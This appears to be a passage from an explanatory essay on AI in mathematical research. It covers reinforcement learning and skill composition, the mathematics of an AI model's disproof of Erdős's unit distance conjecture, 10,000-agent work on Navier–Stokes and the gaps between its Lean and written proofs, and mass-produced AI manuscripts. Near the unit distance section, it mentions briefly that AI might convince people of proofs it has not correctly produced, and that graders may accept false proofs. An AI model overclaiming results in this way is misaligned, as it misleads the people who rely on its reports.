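Most of these experiments used models already trained on large amounts of text, so a combination that looks new may have appeared in their training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a transformer from scratch on a known set of symbol-rewriting chains. Reinforcement learning first made the basic rewrites more reliable, then merged some of them into valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns AB into C and another turns CD into E, a shortcut turns ABD straight into E. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts.

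They also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. This is better evidence about search than the string task, because the model has to work out which simplifications to combine. However, in the symbol experiments, new strategies emerged only if the first stage of training had organised the basic skills into procedures that the model could later compress.

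Reinforcement learning can also separate operations that a model learned as a single step. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic solutions that performed two operations in every step. The models then solved longer problems with an even number of operations but did little better than guessing when the number was odd, since one operation was left over. Reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, enabled them to solve much longer odd ones, even though they were given no worked examples of a single operation.

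Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned Countdown. The model used some expression shapes absent from its training. It learned balanced shapes, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before deeply nested ones, and it had lasting trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)). This may be because a model that generates text from left to right has to write *a* before it has worked out the rest.

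### What this says about frontier models

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to combine skills it already has, including in chains longer than those it practised. They also make it seem unlikely that practising the skills separately would achieve the same result. But they don't show that frontier models became good at long chains this way.

To test whether reinforcement learning taught a frontier model a new combination of skills, a researcher would need the model from before that training, to compare pass@k, and a record of its earlier training data, to check whether the combination was already there. Outside researchers generally have neither for the leading closed models. This missing information could change the answer. *Select and Improve* found that two-part examples in the supervised data determined whether reinforcement learning helped, and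 in Yue's tests distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A developer may use supervised training, distillation and reinforcement learning on one model, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't separate their effects.

Another problem is that the models in these experiments were small, with at most 32 billion parameters and in most cases fewer than 10 billion. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. Frontier agents already interact with tools over many steps, so the limit may not apply to them. A frontier model may also have read so much that few useful combinations are new to it, and reinforcement learning may mainly make rare combinations common.

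A developer could test part of this by choosing a problem that its finished model solves, running the version from before reinforcement learning on it thousands of times, and using a reliable checker to check the answers. If the earlier version sometimes solved it too, training probably made an existing solution more frequent. Thousands of failures would be harder to interpret, since the earlier version might still succeed once in a million attempts.

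## How did a model use number theory to solve a problem in geometry?

Outside researchers can't see how OpenAI trained its models, but they can read one model's answer to a famous problem and a summary of its reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős made the conjecture in 1946 and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The model's answer is a chain of about six steps. Number theorists already knew most of them, but nobody had combined them to place points on a plane.

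### Erdős's grid

Given n points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? A row of points with spacing 1 has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid can have many more pairs at distance 1 if we choose a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1. In a grid with spacing 1, going 8 across and 1 up covers a distance of √65, and so does going 7 across and 4 up, since 8² + 1² = 7² + 4² = 65. Swapping the two numbers and changing directions gives 16 such moves. After we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, a typical point has 16 neighbours at distance 1, so the grid has about 8n such pairs.

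The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But the distance grows too, and the grid has to be much wider than the distance, or most points will lack some of their neighbours. The best trade-off gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, log log n increases without limit, though extremely slowly, and the exponent sinks towards 1.

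Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In the strong form, the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. In the weaker form, it is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Mathematicians could prove only much weaker bounds. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) note in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that an elementary argument gives an upper bound proportional to n^(3/2), and that Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered it to n^(4/3) in 1984. Nobody has improved that exponent since.

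To disprove both forms, one only has to find arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Here δ can be any positive number, however small, as long as it stays fixed as n grows.

### The grid as complex numbers

A complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, can represent the point a units across and b units up from the origin. The grid points are the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers where a and b are integers. The conjugate of z = a + bi is z̄ = a − bi, and z × z̄ = a² + b², the squared distance from the origin to z. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) states that two points are 1 apart when their difference w satisfies w × w̄ = 1.

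This turns a question about distances into one about factors. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives all 16 numbers.

The number of neighbours depends on how many two-way choices the primes provide, and the number of points needed depends on how large the primes are. Erdős's construction is limited because each new choice requires a new, larger prime, and therefore more points.

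### Getting more choices from one prime

Now suppose coordinates may also contain √5. Among the Gaussian integers, 29 has one pair of factors, (5 + 2i)(5 − 2i). With √5 available, it has two pairs:

29 = (1 + √5 + i)(1 + √5 − i) × (1 − √5 + i)(1 − √5 − i)

The extra choice produces new moves of the same length. Besides 5 across and 2 up, we can go 3 across and 2√5 up, because 3² + (2√5)² = 9 + 20 = 29. We now have 16 moves of length √29 instead of 8, without needing a new prime.

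Numbers like these belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions with roots of equations and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi and four once √5 is included. The proof uses fields of degree 2f, made by adding i to a degree-f field of real numbers. A prime that splits as far as possible in such a field gives f pairs, and so f two-way choices. With f = 100, a single prime gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, compared with two in Erdős's construction.

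The drawback is that the points no longer form a grid, and even a tiny disc contains infinitely many of them. To pick out finitely many, we also look at a second copy of each number, with −√5 in place of √5. For example, 9 − 4√5 is only about 0.06, but its copy, 9 + 4√5, is about 17.9. If we require both to be small, only finitely many numbers qualify. In general, each number has f copies, and if we treat them as f complex coordinates, the numbers form a regular lattice in a high-dimensional space.

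The moves must then be short in all f coordinates. Fortunately, in these fields a number with absolute value 1 has absolute value 1 in every copy. The reason is that w × w̄ = 1 is an equation inside the field, and replacing √5 by −√5 throughout a true equation gives another true equation. (This argument needs every copy of the original field to consist of real numbers, so the proof only uses such fields.)

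### Fixed primes and a growing field

The model's proof uses a richer field by keeping the primes fixed and making the field larger and larger. The obvious approach is to choose a field and then take more and more primes, as Erdős did.

The second way works better because the number of neighbours and the number of points both grow exponentially with f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point has at least 2^f neighbours and that the number of points, n, is at most 1,000^f. Since 2 is about the tenth root of 1,000, each point has at least about n^0.1 neighbours, whatever f is. The arrangement then has roughly n^1.1 pairs, which contradicts the conjecture. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026), in *The Minkowski Grid Has Robustly Many Repeated Distances*, describe this as the core insight: with carefully chosen fields, raising the degree can be more efficient than widening the grid.

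The rest of the proof has to show that numbers like the 2 and the 1,000 can stay fixed while f grows. The lattice might become sparser as the degree increases, which would leave too few points in the window. A combination of prime factors also might not correspond to a number in the field.

### An infinite tower of fields

A field's discriminant is a whole number that measures, roughly, how much space there is per lattice point. To compare fields of different degree, mathematicians use the root discriminant, which is the discriminant's absolute value raised to the power 1 ÷ degree. In most families of fields, the root discriminant grows with the degree, but the proof needs a family in which the degree grows without limit while the root discriminant stays below a fixed bound.

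Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to get an infinite sequence of number fields with bounded root discriminants from an infinite class field tower, in which each field contains the one before. In the version by Alon and colleagues, only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 can divide the discriminants, so the root discriminant never exceeds their product, 510,510.

The tower never ends if its group of symmetries is infinite, which can be shown by counting the group's generators and the equations between them, called relations. A group of this kind with d generators must be infinite if it has at most d²/4 relations. This group has 5 generators, so the limit is 6.25. It needs at most 5 relations, so it is infinite.

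But the proof also needs a prime that splits as far as possible in every field of the tower, and forcing this adds another relation. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101. The added relation brings the count to 6, which is still under the limit.

### From factors to numbers

In the Gaussian integers, any product of prime factors is a number. In larger fields, a prime may instead split into ideals, which multiply much like numbers but don't always correspond to a single number. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is a finite number called the class number. The ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number.

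The proof handles this with the pigeonhole principle. For example, if 1,000 letters go into 30 boxes, at least one box contains 34 or more. The prime 101 splits into f conjugate pairs of ideals. There are k + 1 ways to choose k factors from each pair, because the first ideal can be used anywhere from 0 to k times. This gives (k + 1)^f combinations across all the pairs. These fall into h classes, so at least (k + 1)^f ÷ h of them lie in the same class, and their ratios to one fixed member of that class give that many numbers α.

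Dividing each α by its conjugate gives a number with absolute value 1. For example, the Gaussian integer 2 + i gives (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which corresponds to the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Each such number is a move of length 1 in every coordinate.

A large class number could cancel the whole gain, but the discriminant limits the class number to at most r^(2f), where r is the 510,510 from the tower. That leaves at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f moves, and we can make k as large as we like. A larger k also makes the lattice finer, so the window holds more points, but for a given k this effect stays fixed as the field grows.

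### The window and the two bounds

The last step returns to geometry. It uses only the lattice points that lie within a distance R of the centre in each of the f coordinates. If a point lies within R − 1 of the centre in each coordinate, every move keeps it within R, because a move shifts each coordinate by a distance of exactly 1. Dropping all but one of the coordinates then gives points in the plane. Different points stay different, and each move becomes a segment of length 1.

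Lemma 2.1 of the companion paper puts this into numbers. It uses the following quantities:

- R, the radius of the window in each coordinate, which is at least 2
- δ, a gap such that any two lattice points differ by at least δ in some coordinate
- v, a measure of how much sparser the lattice is than this gap would suggest
- u, a number such that there are at least u^f moves.

If P is the resulting set of points in the plane and ν the number of unit-distance pairs in it, then

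2ν ≥ (uπR² ÷ 4vδ²)^f

number of points in P ≤ (9R² ÷ δ²)^f

The first bound multiplies the number of moves by the number of points in the smaller window. For some position of the lattice, that window contains at least as many points as its volume predicts. The factor 2 is there because the product counts each pair twice, once from each end. The second bound holds because points separated by a minimum distance can't be packed too tightly.

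Call the two expressions in brackets A and B. Dividing A by B makes R and δ cancel and leaves uπ ÷ 36v. So A is larger than B exactly when u is greater than 36v/π. In that case,

log(2ν) ÷ log(number of points) ≥ log A ÷ log B > 1

because the power f cancels as well. Now let f grow through the fields of the tower. The sets become as large as we like, but log A ÷ log B stays the same, so the exponent doesn't sink back to 1. In the companion paper's example, v is 255,255, so u has to exceed about 2.9 million. A k of about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ is enough.

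### How much better than the grid?

For that example, the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain is tiny partly because Alon and colleagues took the smallest k that works, so u barely exceeds the threshold. Doubling k in their formula would raise the gain to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. They wanted a short proof, and any positive gain disproves the conjecture.

Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014114. He used a smaller quantity instead of the full class number and let the chosen primes split less than completely, which makes it easier to keep the tower infinite. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports his plain-language explanation that each doubling of the number of points brings about 1 percent more pairs. The 1 percent is the increase in pairs per point.

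For any number of points one could draw, the old grid gives the better guarantee. By a rough calculation, Sawin's bound overtakes it only when n has around 10²¹ digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and a fixed power eventually gives a larger bound than the grid. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best upper bound remains n^(4/3).

### What was already in the literature

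The tower comes from Golod and Shafarevich. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had developed the method of adding relations to make chosen primes split throughout a tower, and had obtained infinitely many such primes in one tower. The pigeonhole step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who credited the idea to Michel and Soundararajan. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number from the step, but the exact size of its denominator mattered. The unit distance proof needs a great many numbers, and their denominators hardly matter.

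Researchers had also used lattices from class field towers to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes. Those problems are about high-dimensional space, so a high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try, whereas the unit distance problem is two-dimensional.

Other mathematicians had counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field of the right type. Alon and colleagues identify the move to fields of ever higher degree as a new part of the AI proof. Someone who knew all the earlier results would still have had to see that this move makes those results useful for a problem about points in a plane.

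### The model's proof and the human version

The explanation above follows the companion paper, which differs from what the model wrote. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, OpenAI's own paper, reprints the model's final response. That response is only a few pages long and already contains the whole chain of steps, from the tower to the projection.

| | The model's answer | The companion paper |
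|---|---|---|
| Tower | Degree grows by powers of 3, starting from a field of degree 3 | Degree grows by powers of 2, starting from the ordinary fractions |
| Primes that split | A large number of them, with one factor from each pair | Only 101, with about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ factors from each pair |
| Size of the gain | Positive, but without a figure | About 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The model's proof requires a more delicate balance between gain and loss. It starts from ℓ auxiliary primes and makes about ℓ²/100 other primes split. Each of these other primes doubles the number of combinations per unit of f, while the logarithm of the loss from the class number grows only like ℓ × log ℓ, so the gain exceeds the loss when ℓ is large enough. Sawin's idea of using a single prime many times removes the need for this comparison, and Victor Wang suggested the simpler tower. The companion paper describes the model's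 version as unnecessarily subtle in retrospect, but Thomas Bloom, another of its nine authors, says the original proof was completely valid.

According to OpenAI's paper, nobody at the company helped the model while it solved the problem. The model received a problem statement written by an AI, and people studied its answer closely only after an automated grader judged it very likely to be correct. They later reorganized the proof and added references and explanations. External mathematicians, including experts in number theory, confirmed that the proof was correct.

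*Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* states a version of the problem for the proof assistant Lean. It specifies ordinary straight-line distance rather than the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. The choice matters because, under the second definition, if half the points lie on each of two short vertical lines 1 unit apart, every pair across the gap is at distance 1. That gives about n²/4 pairs, so the conjecture would be easy to disprove under that definition.

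### What the published reasoning contains

Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* says that OpenAI did not release the model's original output. This seems to be true of the chain of thought but not of the final answer, which OpenAI's paper presents as verbatim. OpenAI published the reasoning only as a rewritten summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The summary is decent evidence of which ideas the model tried, but weaker evidence of how long it spent on each or why it changed approach.

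OpenAI says that the model is general-purpose and that no special software guided it through proof strategies. The model therefore branched and backtracked within its chain of thought, unlike Bolzano or the AI co-mathematician, where a harness organises much of the search.

Early in the summary, the model calculates how many pairs Erdős's grid gives and compares other constructions with that number. Separate copies of a good arrangement add points without increasing the number of pairs per point. Taking all sums of subsets of d steps of length 1 in unrelated directions gives 2^d points with d neighbours each. This makes ½ n log₂ n pairs, fewer than the grid gives when n is large. The corners of regular polygons provide too few directions for the number of coordinates they need. Powers of (3 + 4i)/5 lead back to the Gaussian integers. The model also looks for a proof of the conjecture, but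 the standard methods give no upper bound better than n^(4/3).

The model uses that ceiling to check its reasoning. At one point, it supposes that the prime 2 splits completely in a field of high degree, and a quick count suggests nearly n² pairs. This can't be right, since no arrangement has more than about n^(4/3). The model concludes that the count leaves out something that reduces the total, and looks for it in the discriminant and in the size of the numbers involved. The failed check leads it to conditions under which the idea might work, "a tower with bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime splitting completely". The final proof relies on exactly this combination, though with primes other than 2.

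But the model didn't recognise the solution straight away. It wrote that it had no ready-made theorem for the purpose, then tried several other constructions, some of them hopeless, before returning to number fields.

One of those later ideas uses units, which are whole numbers of a field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the field. The model estimates that a large supply of suitable units could exceed the bound in the strong form of the conjecture by a slowly growing factor. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* carries out a closely related plan and gets n^(1 + c × log log log n/log log n) pairs. This refutes the strong form but not the weak one, because the exponent still tends to 1 as n grows. It also means there was more than one working chain for the model to find.

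Arul Shankar, a number theorist who wrote part of the companion paper, notes that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it wrote a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar attributes this to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning towards constructions.

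The prompt may also have contributed. Under its terms, a proof and a disproof were equally acceptable, and partial progress would not count. A mathematician who meets the problem as "Erdős's conjecture" starts with a strong hint that the statement is true, although it is false.

### Why people had not found it

Bloom lists four things that would all have had to be true of the same good mathematician:

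1. They spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. They seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős repeatedly said he believed it.
3. They think it worthwhile to carry the grid over to other number fields, and put in the time to explore this.
4. They know enough class field theory to see that existing results can supply the towers.

Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, came close when he briefly tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He thought of raising the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. There are too many things to decide at once, such as how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to demand, and more splitting makes the fields harder to find. He suspects that AI systems have an advantage here because they can explore such problems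 for longer without getting overwhelmed.

Sawin gives a more technical reason in the companion paper. Suppose a mathematician reaches Bloom's third condition and tries the natural generalization, which is to take one richer field and look at larger and larger regions of it. For large sizes, the number of available prime ideals below a given size is almost the same in every field, so the calculation gives Erdős's old bound again, to leading order, whichever field one picks. Nothing in that result suggests that the choice of field matters or that a whole sequence of fields is worth trying. Because this natural first attempt doesn't improve the bound, someone who judged the idea by that attempt would have dropped it.

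Melanie Matchett Wood, who co-wrote the companion paper, warns against drawing hasty conclusions. She believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled it a month earlier and asked it to look for one, and if its members had spent as much time on that as they spent on the AI proof. But there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group, or for the experts to agree to work on this problem.

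Later work makes Wood's view plausible. Within weeks, Sawin had an explicit exponent. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, about sums and products, and Lee and colleagues found a proof that avoids the class number altogether. However, all of them had the model's proof to start from, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bloom as saying that people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible. The group Wood imagines would also have an advantage the model lacked, because telling it to find a counterexample would meet Bloom's second condition and choosing its members would meet the fourth. Her claim is about whether people could have carried out the search, and it leaves open how they would have known to begin it.

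Her other caution is that a published success doesn't show how often an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. It later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing time, but those measurements don't show how the model did on the rest of the collection or how many false proofs the automated grader accepted.

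Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Here the problem was famous and the argument was short, so experts were willing to check the argument. Wang thinks fewer people might have volunteered to check a somewhat longer proof.

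## What happens when the search is run at large scale?

The unit distance proof came from a model that worked without special software to organise the search. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported two much larger efforts. In September, it had about 10,000 agents working together on a single problem. In October, it published the results of a mostly standard procedure it had run on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of computing.

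### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The September problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had worked on this for roughly 90 years, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

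OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI then tried a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

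The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents probably did most of their reasoning separately and shared only a small part of it.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The internal model's real cost is unknown, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives a similar estimate of several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

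### What the agents proved

For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration, which are differences in pressure, friction with the neighbouring fluid, and the outside force.

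In OpenAI's solution, a smooth force (one with no jumps, corners or infinite values) acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

This would be easy if any force f were allowed. One could write down a flow that breaks down, substitute it into the equation and set f equal to the remainder. But the remainder usually becomes infinite too. The agents needed a flow for which the equation's other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

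A much simpler equation shows how a mild force can lead to an infinite speed:

dv/dt = v² + 1

The term v² represents the motion's effect on its own growth, and the 1 is a constant outside force. Starting from rest, the speed at time t is tan t, which becomes infinite at about t = 1.57. If we turned the force off at t = 1, the speed would still become infinite, because by then the v² term alone can sustain the growth.

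The Clay problem on the Navier–Stokes equations has four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Under C and D, some smooth force can make it break down. OpenAI proved C and D. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that A and B remain open. OpenAI's flow therefore seems to need its force right up to the breakdown. If the force could stop a moment earlier, the flow at that moment would be a smooth starting point for a breakdown without any force, and A or B would be false.

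Scientific American reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts take the problem to mean the version without a force. It isn't clear whether the method can be extended to that version.

The main building blocks came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta, they combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that breaks down. The combined force may not be smooth, even though each layer's force is.

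Simple waves show how this can happen. The waves cos x, cos(2x)/2, cos(4x)/4 and so on are each smooth, but their infinite sum is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. If the later waves shrink much faster, for example cos x, cos(2x)/2, cos(4x)/16, cos(8x)/512, the sum is smooth. A Navier–Stokes proof of this type has to keep the combined force smooth without removing the breakdown. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed this, and the AI-assisted work seems to have supplied this step.

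### What people decided

The agents found the proof, but people made several decisions about where and how they searched. According to OpenAI's account, its researchers:

- chose the problems, after hearing the rumours
- gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that some looked for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown
- added easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down without an outside force
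- moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, and gave them the Euler solution
- switched to a further trained version of the model during the run
- encouraged different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on.

The group that found the proof had received findings collected in this way.

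The Euler result came from a neighbouring problem, but it was still a progress signal, and the researchers used it to decide which of their searches was most promising and acted on that. Assigning the statements to separate groups of agents also removed one of the obstacles that Bloom described for the unit distance problem, because some agents had to look for a breakdown even if they did not expect one.

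We can't easily tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI has not reported a comparison with 100 agents, or with 10,000 agents that received no outside help. The model was also improving during the run. The result therefore shows what the whole arrangement could do, including its human managers, but not which part was responsible. The failures on the other Millennium problems are also weak evidence about the model's limits, because OpenAI moved agents off those problems before the problems had received the same effort.

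### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved several related problems with the help of AI models. One of their results was a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Like OpenAI's proof, their results relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

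Live Science reports that Buckmaster was alarmed when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force. He and Alpöge had reached their Euler result on 15 August, also using a force, and he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. They had also used OpenAI's products in their research. According to Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, Bubeck told him that the model had not looked at their data, but Bubeck would not say whether it had been trained on user data. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their work and that he was not accusing anyone.

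OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the Euler problem with a force, and notes that its own Euler result is for a fluid without one. In its first statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

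The two statements can both be true, because the firmer one covers only two months, which include the result of 15 August but not the slow work of the preceding year. OpenAI's use of a force also has an ordinary explanation. Statements C and D explicitly allow one, the company says it tried all four statements, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where they may have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Independent discovery is therefore plausible but not proven. Outsiders would need to see the training data and the agents' records to settle the matter.

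The rumour probably influenced the search, whatever those records contain. It was wrong in detail, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Millennium problem, but it convinced OpenAI that the attempt was worthwhile.

### What the Lean proof settles

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but they have learned little from it so far. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting.

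Much of their confidence comes from the Lean version of the proof, which differs from the English one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the English proof does, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the English proof is correct.

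Suppose a paper states a lemma for every function whose values stay between −1 and 1, but the Lean version also requires the slope to stay between −1 and 1. The function sin(100x) meets the first condition but not the second, because its slope reaches 100. The Lean proof may be correct, but it doesn't cover sin(100x), so the paper's lemma could still be false for that function. If the paper later applies the lemma to sin(100x), the Lean proof doesn't support that step.

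The Lean proof as a whole can still be sound if it meets the stronger conditions wherever it uses the lemma. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

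There are really four questions here, and Lean answers only one of them by itself.

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Navier–Stokes, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean proof establish the Lean statement? | Lean | Yes |
| Does the Lean statement express the Clay problem? | People who check the statement and its definitions | Hansen thinks so |
| Does the Lean proof match the written proof? | People who compare the two | No |
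| Is the written proof correct? | Experts who check its argument | Probably, but Lean does not guarantee it |

The second question matters most for whether the problem is solved. For example, if the formal statement allowed a force that isn't smooth, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier statement than the Clay problem. The definitions matter as much as the main sentence, as with the definition of distance in the unit distance problem.

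*The Positive Defect Problem* shows how little a Lean certificate can cover. It proposes a way to attack the Navier–Stokes problem without a force, and Lean has checked every implication in it. But its Lean library proves facts about sequences and functions of time, and includes neither a fluid nor the Navier–Stokes equation. The connection to fluids is assumed. The paper states this openly, but a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" could easily think that Lean had checked the connection too.

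### One procedure on 4,000 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. A family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, Paradigm 3, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* attributes the same number to OpenAI's repository.

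Most results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Only ten families of results came with their prompts and summaries of the model's attempts.

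The prompt seems to have discouraged the model from giving up. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt included an instruction to find a full solution even if the problem was "open". The unit distance prompt was similar, with no credit given for partial progress.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens. If all 4,000 attempts used that much, the total would be 4 to 80 billion tokens, fewer than the agents used on Navier–Stokes alone. So if OpenAI's description of the procedure is accurate, many research results don't require a very large team of agents. Navier–Stokes may still have required one, since nobody has reported how far the model gets on that problem in three hours.

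At least two prominent results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a major question in geometry, for a special class called CM abelian varieties. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced.

Mathematicians already knew that the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, with real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. The new paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Previous results excluded only a thin region along each edge, which narrows higher up the strip.

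One consequence is that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis would give a bound of about 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors in both cases. So the paper is a large advance on earlier results but still far from the full hypothesis.

The zeta result also has unusually good formal support. Leech and colleagues say that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. A short statement with standard definitions is less likely to differ from the intended theorem than a long one with definitions written specially for the proof. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

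But the result is poor evidence of what one agent can do in three hours. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the others, and OpenAI says people edited the text to make it easier to read.

### Corrections and unchecked results

Early reports counted fewer Lean proofs than later ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems (34 percent). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 percent, or about 156 families. OpenAI may have added proofs in the meantime, as it had promised, or the two sources may have counted differently. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about 42 percent on 29 November.

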